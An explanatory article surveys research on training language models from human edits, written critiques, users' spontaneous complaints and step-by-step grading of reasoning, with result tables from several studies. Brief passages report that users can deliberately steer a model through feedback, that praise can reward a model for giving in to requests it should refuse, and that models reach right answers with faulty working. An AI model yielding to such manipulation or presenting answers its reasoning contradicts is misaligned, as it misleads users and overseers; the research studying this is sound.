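Learning from cost does not depend on the assumption about how people edit. It needs little data if the starting model already gives ideal answers fairly often and the cost is easy to predict. But the proof relies on a cautious cost estimate that is generally impractical to compute, and the team did not run this method.

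For the experiments they borrowed PRELUDE's two tasks and again used a language model as the user. A "strong" editor applied every hidden preference at once, and a "weak" one applied only some of them each time. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then measured how much a strong editor still changed, as a share of the answer's length:

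| Training method | Summaries, strong editor's data | Summaries, weak editor's data | Emails, strong editor's data | Emails, weak editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

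Weak edits made fine-tuning much less effective on summaries, as the theory predicts, but had only a slight effect on emails. DPO worked better than fine-tuning with weak edits. With a strong editor, however, summaries needed more editing after DPO than with no training, which the theory does not explain. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off long repetitions before scoring.

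Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone. The last method tracks how much editing each model's answers need on average during use and favours the model that needs the least, while still trying the less-used ones. Misra and colleagues stress that it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but its gap was 0.159, against 0.161 for the added losses, which is effectively a tie. The guarantees cover each of the three signals separately, so the evidence for combining them comes from these simulated users.

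### A model that edits another model

Developers can also use edits to train a separate editing model. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected such data from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Two models answered each prompt. Three to five people then commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words, beginning with how helpful it was. They could look things up online but not use language models.

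For each answer, the team kept the three comments that agreed most and gave them to different people, who edited the answer to address the comments and summarized their changes. The team dropped answers that most commenters had called perfectly helpful, because they needed no edit, and those that most had called not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. That left 14,461 edited answers, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Editors made the programming answers about a third longer, probably by adding explanations and handling more cases, and kept the others at roughly the same length.

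Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were trained on this data. One, the feedback model, learned to write comments on answers. The other, the edit model, learned to produce the human edit from the prompt, the answer and the comments. After training, a third model writes an answer and the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The edit model then rewrites the answer using up to three of those comments, excluding any comment that the answer is perfect.

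The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about programming. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval does something similar with 805 easier requests. The answering model here was NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B:

| Set-up | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model alone | 57.6 | 85.0 |
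| Feedback model and edit model | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, edit model without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained and used without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Feedback model, with the answering model doing the edit | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Answering model comments on and edits its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |

On easy requests, editing without the comments gave the best score. On difficult ones, only the set-ups with the trained feedback model beat the unedited answers. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so no single comparison in that column is strong evidence. The gain was much clearer for a weaker answering model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8. The size of the editor also matters, since feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter answering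 model from 18.3 to 15.8.

The team's headline score took far more computation. With eight drafts per request and 16 useful comments on each draft, the Arena Hard score rose to 91.0. A newer model for selecting the best edited draft raised it to 92.7, which on 5 March 2025 was higher than DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4). But the same answering model scored 88.5 without any editing when the older selection model chose the best of 16 drafts, and this took about as much computation as reaching 91.0. Editing therefore seems to account for roughly 2.5 of the 7.7 points in the total gain.

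In a small test, in-house annotators also preferred the edited answers more often than the originals. They compared answers to 50 new prompts, 44 of which gave usable judgements. They preferred the edited version in 16 cases and the original in 7, and rated the two about the same in 21. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the answering model on edited answers produced by the full system. The fine-tuned model scored 88.4 on Arena Hard without an editor, so a model can gain much of the benefit of editing through training.

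### Editors who ignored comments and a model that changed nothing

Early in this project, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In one case, a commenter objected that an answer about destination weddings contained a needless point on "unique experiences". A good edit removed only that point, while a bad one also removed a paragraph on the local economy and added advice on vendor prices and the legal side of marrying abroad.

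When the researchers looked into such disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often. They suspect this is because an editor who admits to a serious fault has to fix it, while a commenter only has to mention it. Deleting is also quicker than writing, and the bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33.

The second problem appeared in training. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the comments named clear faults. No human editor had done that. Wang and colleagues believe the cause is the token-by-token loss. In the savings example, a model that copies the original gets 20 of the 25 words in the edited answer right. In a long answer with one wrong sentence, copying would get nearly everything right.

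The team fixed both problems with a form of preference label. They sent the bad edits back for rework and kept both versions, which gave 3,274 cases with a good edit and a bad one. They paired each good edit with the bad edit and with an unedited copy, trained a reward model on these pairs, and used it for reinforcement learning. The edit model clearly stopped returning unedited copies, but its score on Arena Hard rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

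### What writers change, and how long it takes

Edits also show fairly directly what skilled people dislike in model prose. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had written the paragraphs after being told to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and assigned each to one of seven categories drawn from an earlier round of free comments.

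Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. The three models had much the same faults in similar proportions, and the writers, who did not know which model had produced a paragraph, rated them about equally. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' paragraphs. Preference labels could hardly have revealed any of this, because an overseer can't use faults that two paragraphs share to choose between them.

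When experts later compared versions, they tended to prefer the writers' edits to a language model's edits, and the language model's edits to the unedited text. This supports the assumption that an edited answer is better than the original, at least when the editors are professionals. But such editing is slow, with writers taking around three hours to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs, averaging about 200 words each, for $100.

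The amount of editing is at best a rough guide to an answer's quality, but it is a better guide to the effort spent editing. Paragraphs that the writers rated lower received more changes, but the correlation was only −0.31 (−1 would be a perfect match). In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four accounting experts each edit a model's answers to the same 200 questions, with a correct reference answer beside them, and timed all 800 edits. Levenshtein distance, a standard measure of how much a text has changed, had a correlation of 0.68 with the time taken.

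Part of the mismatch comes from copying and moving text. Pasting a paragraph from the reference answer takes seconds but counts as hundreds of changed characters. Devatine and Abraham therefore propose a different distance:

d(S → T) = LZ(S followed by T) − LZ(S)

S is the original text and T is the edited text. LZ is the number of chunks into which a compression algorithm divides a text, where each chunk is the longest stretch that has occurred earlier. Moving a paragraph without changing it adds only a chunk or two. This measure correlated with editing time at 0.71. The experts could also copy from the reference answer, and counting it as part of S raised the correlation to 0.81. For Levenshtein distance, including the reference answer lowered the correlation to 0.59.

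Neither measure is a very good guide to how much thinking an edit takes. In a separate set of translations corrected by five professionals, the new distance had correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with the number of keystrokes but only 0.55 to 0.73 with time, and Levenshtein distance did about the same. Someone who replaces 305 with 315.25 has to redo the sum first but types only a few characters, so training on the amount of editing gives the error little weight.

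### What the edited text does not show

Suppose the overseer deletes the tax remark and leaves the sum alone. They may have checked 305 and wrongly accepted it, or they may never have looked at it. The saved text is the same either way, and all the methods treat the unchanged sum as approved. Fine-tuning makes 305 more probable, and so does SALT, because the overseer kept it. CIPHER treats a small enough edit as evidence that its description was right. A preference label for the same answer would be less misleading because it does not mark any particular sentence as correct.

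Some evidence suggests that an editor leaving a passage unchanged is only a weak sign that the passage is good. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three of their writers. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3, and they agreed only moderately on which passages needed work. In one paragraph, two writers changed a line about "an unsettling sense of mystery", each for a different reason, and the third left it as it was. If only the third had edited that paragraph, the line would have entered the training data as good prose. The researchers had paid these professional writers and urged them to improve the text as they saw fit. A user who needs an email in five minutes will presumably leave more flaws uncorrected.

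Small corrections can also leave a bad answer standing. An overseer in a hurry might change only the last figure of the savings answer:

> For the third year, add 0.05 to get 1.1525. The interest is 315.25, and it is tax-free.

After the edit, the result is correct, but the method is still wrong and no longer leads to it. The edit cost is only 1, which makes the original look nearly perfect, and a model fine-tuned on the edited text learns to present a figure that its working contradicts. Larger structural faults are even less likely to appear in the data. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for changes to phrases, clauses and sentences, and Wang and colleagues excluded answers that needed rewriting from scratch. Someone who writes a demonstration doesn't start from a model's answer, so they don't inherit its bad structure.

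An edit does not show why someone made it. A clinician who shortens a note may have found an error or may prefer short notes, and Yao and colleagues warn that they cannot distinguish these reasons from their data. The model should correct an error for every user but apply a preference for short notes only to that clinician's notes. A one-sentence explanation from the clinician would be enough to show which reason applied.

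## What does a model learn when people say what is wrong?

A critique supplies the reason that an edit leaves out. For the savings answer that ends in 305, an overseer might write:

> In the third year you added 0.05 instead of multiplying by 1.05 again. The question doesn't specify whether the interest is taxed, so the answer should leave that out.

A model that follows this critique should produce the same text as the overseer's edit, with 1.1025 × 1.05 = 1.157625 for the third year, interest of 315.25 and no remark about tax.

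The overseer had to spot the wrong step but didn't have to calculate 315.25. A critique in the prompt can improve one answer, but the next person who asks about compound interest won't include a critique. To improve later answers, training has to make the model answer as if the critique were already in the prompt.

### Turning critiques into demonstrations

The simplest way to do this is to let the model revise its answer and then use the revision as a demonstration. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call this imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). Some of them had first tried it on summaries in 2022. For computer programs it has five steps:

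1. The model writes programs for a task, and the developers pick out one that fails its tests.
2. A person writes what is wrong with the program and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the reviser, reads the task, the failed program and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. The developers keep a revision that passes the tests.
5. They fine-tune the original model to produce that revision from the task description alone.

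The last step, fine-tuning on the revision, removes the need for a critique. In one example, the task was to add up every other number in a list, but the model's program added up all of them. In the critique, a person pointed this out and suggested going through the list in steps of two. After fine-tuning on the revised program, the model should write the correct program on the first attempt.

The team tested ILF with CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, on MBPP, a collection of 974 Python problems for beginners. For training they used only problems that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. The reviser, another copy of CodeGen-Mono, learned its job from 44 critiques with matching repairs, all written by people. It then worked through critiques for 128 other problems and found a correct revision for 78 of them. Those 78 programs were the whole training set for the final model.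 These are the results on 100 test problems:

| Fine-tuned on | Correct at the first attempt | Correct within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Revisions based on InstructGPT's critiques | 25% | 59% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 22% to 36%, but the 22% is the score of a model that got worse after fine-tuning on MBPP's solutions. The gain over the original model is ten points. The gain over training on human repairs is three points at the first attempt and zero within ten attempts, which is close to a tie on 100 problems. Matching that method would still be useful if critiques are easier to write than repairs, though ILF also needed 44 repairs to train the reviser.

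Correct solutions probably helped so little because fine-tuning on them has to change the model more. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to more of MBPP's solutions than of the revisions. A revision starts from the model's own program, so it stays closer to what the model would write anyway.

Annotators read 5,000 Reddit posts and, for each, named the most important shortcoming of a model's summary. A language model then wrote five revisions and, because summaries have no tests to pass, also judged which one best followed the critique. This was a weak filter, since its choice beat a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

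The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on summaries the annotators wrote gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the model's uncorrected summaries gave 27.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.7 points, so the critiques helped only slightly.

The same annotators had also given preference labels, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared directly. A scoring model trained on those labels, used to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model, beat all the fine-tuned models. This took far more computation, because the existing model had to write 64 summaries for every one used. When the scoring model instead picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on critiques, its picks won 50.8% of comparisons, level with human writers. The critiques and the preference labels therefore seem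 to have taught different things, though the 50.8% figure comes from a separate round of judging.

An overseer who edits an answer knows exactly what text will enter the training data. In ILF, the person who writes the critique doesn't have to see the revision. If they mention only the multiplication, the revision may keep the tax remark or add a new mistake. Tests can catch many such mistakes in a program, but only the weak filter checked the summaries. Longer critiques don't solve the problem either, because the reviser succeeded less often when the critique covered more bugs.

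### Training the first attempt on the second

ILF trains the model only on revisions that succeed, but reinforcement learning can also use those that fail. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which a model answers, receives a critique and tries again, with a reward for each attempt.

The obvious approach, training the model to maximise its total reward over both attempts, improves the second attempt because the model gets better at using critiques, but it may not improve the first. The first attempt responds to the question alone, while the second responds to a prompt that also includes the first answer and the critique. Making 315.25 more probable after "you added 0.05 instead of multiplying" need not make it more probable after the question alone. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always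 tell the truth, this training gave 35.2% accuracy at the first attempt, slightly less than the 37.3% from ordinary reinforcement learning with one attempt and no critiques.

Song and colleagues' first remedy is self-distillation. It takes the revised answer y′ and trains the model as if it had given that answer to the original question x. Each update changes log π(y′ | x) in proportion to:

A = reward of y′ − baseline

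Training makes the revision more probable as a first answer when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. The baseline is a typical reward for the same question. Subtracting it makes training less noisy, because the model learns from whether an answer was better or worse than usual.

The usual baseline, the average reward of the revisions themselves, fails when every revision is right. Suppose the model tries the savings question eight times and gets it right twice, then gets all eight revisions right after the critiques. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the revisions average 1, so A = 1 − 1 = 0 for each of them. The model learns nothing from these revisions, although its first attempts are still wrong three times out of four. Good critiques make this common. If each revision has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right in 66% of cases.

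Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which is 0.25 in this example. Every revision now has A = 0.75, so all eight make the correct method more likely as a first answer. The updates fall to zero only when the first attempts are also correct.

Because the model wrote the revisions after reading the critiques, training should in principle weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than a billionth, while another revision may have a weight many times larger. Such weights made training unstable even when the team limited their size. Leaving them out worked better, although it introduces some bias.

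The second remedy keeps the ordinary training on two attempts and also trains the model to predict the critique, such as "you added 0.05 instead of multiplying", from the question and the answer. It uses the same token-by-token loss as supervised fine-tuning. The argument is that critiques give the model something to learn from when it is bad at a task and rarely earns a reward. Before training, the model solved 0.1% of one kind of grid puzzle, so a thousand attempts would produce about one reward but 999 critiques, each of which can name a specific error. To predict them, the model has to develop internal features that separate good answers from bad ones, and it can use the same features when it answers. Song and colleagues prove a version of this, but only for a simplified model early in training.

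The table gives scores at the first attempt, without any critique. Story writing is on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Task | Before training | One attempt, no critique | Two attempts, ordinary training | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Grid puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
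| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2024) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Ordinary training barely helps the first attempt, except on the grid puzzles, where it did nearly as well as the new methods. Self-distillation worked less well when the team replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

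All of these critiques were written by a model, Qwen3-235B. It is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model being trained, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. A model can also comment on every attempt throughout training, which would take people far too long. The experiments show that a model can learn from critiques, but they do not measure the value of human critiques. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier and to need filtering. Chen and colleagues' study is more informative about human critiques, and it found smaller gains.

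### Models that do not take the point

All of this depends on the model using the critique well. In the MBPP experiment, 50 of the 128 critiques added nothing to the final training data because no revision passed the tests. Revisions can fail because the critique was poor or because the model used it badly.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to separate the two. They gave models questions with known answers and up to ten attempts at each. After every wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter kept it from revealing the answer.

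Detailed feedback helped a lot. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The models' scores rose quickly for two to four rounds but then levelled off. Even the best models stayed below what they would have scored if they had acted on all the usable feedback, by 15 to 25 points on AIME and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

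The team then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and version, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the model not acting on clear and correct feedback. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options already identified as wrong.

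The cause is unknown. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link with the model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. More random sampling barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but scores still fell short of the target.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Training can also help. Before Chen and colleagues trained their reviser, it repaired 13.8% of programs within ten attempts when given the right critique and 4.0% when given a critique of a different program, so it was using the critiques, but not very well. Fine-tuning on the 44 examples raised the repair rate with the right critique to 47%. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with their edit model, which often returned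 answers unchanged.

### Comments that spread too far

A model can also follow a comment where it does not apply. For example, an overseer who writes "leave out the tax remark" still wants the model to answer when someone asks how much tax they owe.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this with 100 comments that each apply only in some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. Their method, C3PO, starts from one such comment and builds its own training data. GPT-4 makes up requests to which the comment applies and others that look similar but fall outside it. The team adds a fixed set of unrelated requests. The model being trained answers them all, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the comment. Training combines three losses:

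loss = DPO(revised answer beats original, where the comment applies) + λ₁ · fine-tuning(original answers, unrelated requests) + λ₂ · fine-tuning(original answers, similar requests)

The first part teaches the change and the other two hold the model's behaviour steady elsewhere. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they do so. The team measured how much better the model followed the comment where it applied (1 is best) and how much its behaviour changed where it did not (0 is best). GPT-4 did most of the scoring:

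| Method | Follows the comment where it applies | Changes where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers only | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Models trained with C3PO follow a comment somewhat less closely but apply it much less often to requests it does not cover. Putting the comment in the prompt caused a lot of unwanted change, even with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. Fine-tuning only on revised answers, which is close to what ILF does, also made the model apply the comment too widely.

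The remedy depends on GPT-4 correctly inferring from one sentence where the comment applies. GPT-4 also generated many of the test requests, so a wrong inference could go unnoticed. The person who wrote the comment could check those requests, which would probably take less time than judging hundreds of answers.

### Complaints people make anyway

People often criticise models without being asked. They write "that's wrong" or "I meant the other one", or they rephrase their question. If developers could use these messages, they would have a huge number of critiques at no extra cost.

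In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for user feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One author first read a sample and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of 223 usable conversations. Only nine were positive. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased a request, and in 18 the user said what was wrong and how to fix it.

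The team then had an open model, Mixtral, search the whole collection for feedback. Only 334,319 conversations were long enough to contain any, and Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples from them. On the sample read by hand, 43% of the examples it extracted were correct, and it found 58% of the feedback present.

Training on about 8,400 answers that users had praised produced a model that GPT-4 preferred to the original in 78% of comparisons. The original was a base model with no training as an assistant, so almost any conversations might have helped it. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%. Adding answers that users had complained about, with a method that learns from single good and bad answers instead of pairs, raised the figure from 78% to 79%. The feedback itself therefore seems to have added only a few points. This training also reduced every remark to good or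 bad, which discards the explanation of what was wrong that a critique can give and a preference label can't.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use the content of users' complaints to train models. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers users had complained about, once given the complaint and once given only the original question. The team fine-tuned two small models on each set of rewrites, using conversations from two sources. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions, including the complaints raised the score in three of the four combinations of model and source and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. This may be because a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

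Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for giving in to requests it should have refused, to encourage it to continue. Training on praised answers would then teach the model to give in to such requests.

The newest method does not need to extract or classify anything. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in an answer with and without the user's next message in the prompt:

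signal for token yᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Suppose the user replies to the savings answer with "you should have multiplied in the third year". If the model gave "305" a probability of 75% without this message and 10% with it, the signal is log(0.10/0.75) = −2.01, and training makes "305" less probable. For "1.1025", which was right, the signal should be close to zero. Unlike a preference label, this method can mark the words that the complaint is about. If the user changes the subject, the signal is close to zero throughout and the model learns almost nothing.

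The team trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they were likely to contain feedback. Most of the gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard requests from a newer version of Arena Hard. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on the hard requests. The method also adapted models to individual tastes within a few hundred exchanges, but other language models simulated the users.

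The signal comes from the model's own reading of the user's message, so its quality depends on how well the model judges whether the user is right. If a user wrongly insists on 305 and the model tends to give way, the model assigns the correct figure a lower probability after reading the complaint, and training carries that change over to later conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model this way, since the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt for interpreting what users say, but they did not test this.

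## Does training improve when the reasoning is judged as well as the answer?

An overseer can show where an answer went wrong without writing a comment, by marking its steps one at a time. Here is the savings answer with two kinds of mark:

| Step | Judgement of the step | Judgement of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After two years the factor is 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025. | Correct | |
| 2. For the third year, add 0.05 to get 1.1525. | Incorrect (first error) | |
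| 3. The interest is 305, and it is tax-free. | Not judged | Wrong (should be 315.25) |

Outcome supervision trains on the last column and process supervision on the middle one. The two columns can differ. For example, the hurried edit corrected only the final figure, so the result passes but the reasoning still fails.

Overseers often stop at the first error because later steps are hard to judge fairly. Step 3, for example, correctly calculates 15.25% of 2,000 as 305, but the result is wrong because it relies on an earlier error. However, if overseers stop at that error, nobody judges the tax remark.

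Marking the steps of one answer can give more information than a preference label, which compares two answers. In a ten-step solution, the first error can be at any step or there can be none, which makes 11 possibilities, or up to 3.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for a preference label. But the overseer has to follow the reasoning to mark the steps, whereas they can choose between two answers without finding the mistake in either.

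### From marks to a score

Developers use the marks to train a process reward model. It takes the question and the solution up to the end of a step, and estimates the probability that the step is correct. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the overseer's label. An outcome reward model is trained the same way, but on labels that depend only on the final answer.

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied them in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. If each score is the chance that a step is right given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. If the three savings steps score 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the product is 0.06. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest score, another common choice, which here is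 0.10. The average would be 0.56, which hides the error.

Adding up step scores misleads more as solutions get longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process that has 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all of them are is only 37%. Multiplying the scores is slightly biased against long solutions, because twenty sound steps at 0.98 each come to only 0.67. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, multiplying picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, barely more than the 77.6% from using the lowest step score.

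A trained reward model can be used to pick the best of many solutions without changing the model that wrote them, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The team counted the steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The cleaned data contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

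They measured two kinds of error. One was the share of wrong final answers. The other was the share of *correct* final answers with at least one faulty step, which annotators estimated from 200 problems per model. In each case the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one, by majority vote or with a reward model:

| How the model was trained | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers, faulty working |
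|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model, also used as the reward | 12.7% | 3.4% |
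| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model, also used as the reward | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning, which was worst in models trained directly on final answers. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. One of these models correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

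Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare. Training with these scores as the reward, and with no human solutions beyond five worked examples in the prompt, cut faulty working from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The figures for faulty working are also rough, since the 3.5% in the table would be 0.5% if both annotators had to object to a step and 6.5% if one was enough.

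Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a dataset with about 80 times as many labels. PRM800K has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a much harder collection. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers gave them the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid tying them to one method. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

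The team mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They retrained the model and repeated the process, ten times in all. A later simulation suggested that one label on a solution chosen this way is about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

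The finished process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, more than the outcome reward model or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that it could score too highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

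This comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model from over ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using the large process reward model instead of people to label solutions for small models. The small models all learned from the same solutions and differed only in their labels. Those trained with step labels performed best at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model, which rejected correct answers with faulty working, gave better results than labels based only on the final answer.

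Lightman and colleagues point to the amount of feedback to explain why they found an advantage in final answers and Uesato and colleagues found almost none. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale results, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The harder problems in the Lightman study probably mattered too. When most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, marking one as wrong adds little unless the feedback also shows where it went wrong.

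Lightman and colleagues showed that reward models trained on step labels are better at judging finished solutions, but they never used those reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train on both kinds of reward, and the results were 12.9% and 12.7%. By 2023 there was good evidence that human step labels improve the selection of solutions, but very little that they improve the model that writes them.

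### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

Suppose a solution has H steps, each with a true score, but developers see only the total. They can look for step scores that add up to the totals they observed, by minimising

Σ (sum of estimated step scores − observed total)²

Errors in the reasoning can cancel. An estimate that puts step 1 too high and step 2 too low by the same amount still gives the right total.

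Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this does only limited damage if many solutions pass through the same situations. If thousands of solutions reach 1.1025 and then continue in different ways, an estimate that overvalues the steps leading there must undervalue every continuation by about the same amount for the totals to fit. An error shared by all the continuations does not change which one looks best.

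Their condition is about coverage. For each situation and each step a model might take there, compare how often the trained model does this with how often the model that produced the data did. The largest such ratio is C. If C = 10, nothing the trained model does is more than ten times as common as it was in the data. The error in estimating how well a model performs is then at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

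where n is the number of solutions, M the number of scoring functions under consideration and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. To keep this limit fixed while H doubles, n has to grow eightfold. That is a heavy price, but it is far from exponential growth, and the true price may be lower.

The result extends to preference labels, with an additional factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest total score a solution can have. This factor is 7.4 for V = 1 and about 1,200 for V = 3. It comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. When one answer is far better than the other, nearly every overseer picks it, so the labels no longer show how much better it is.

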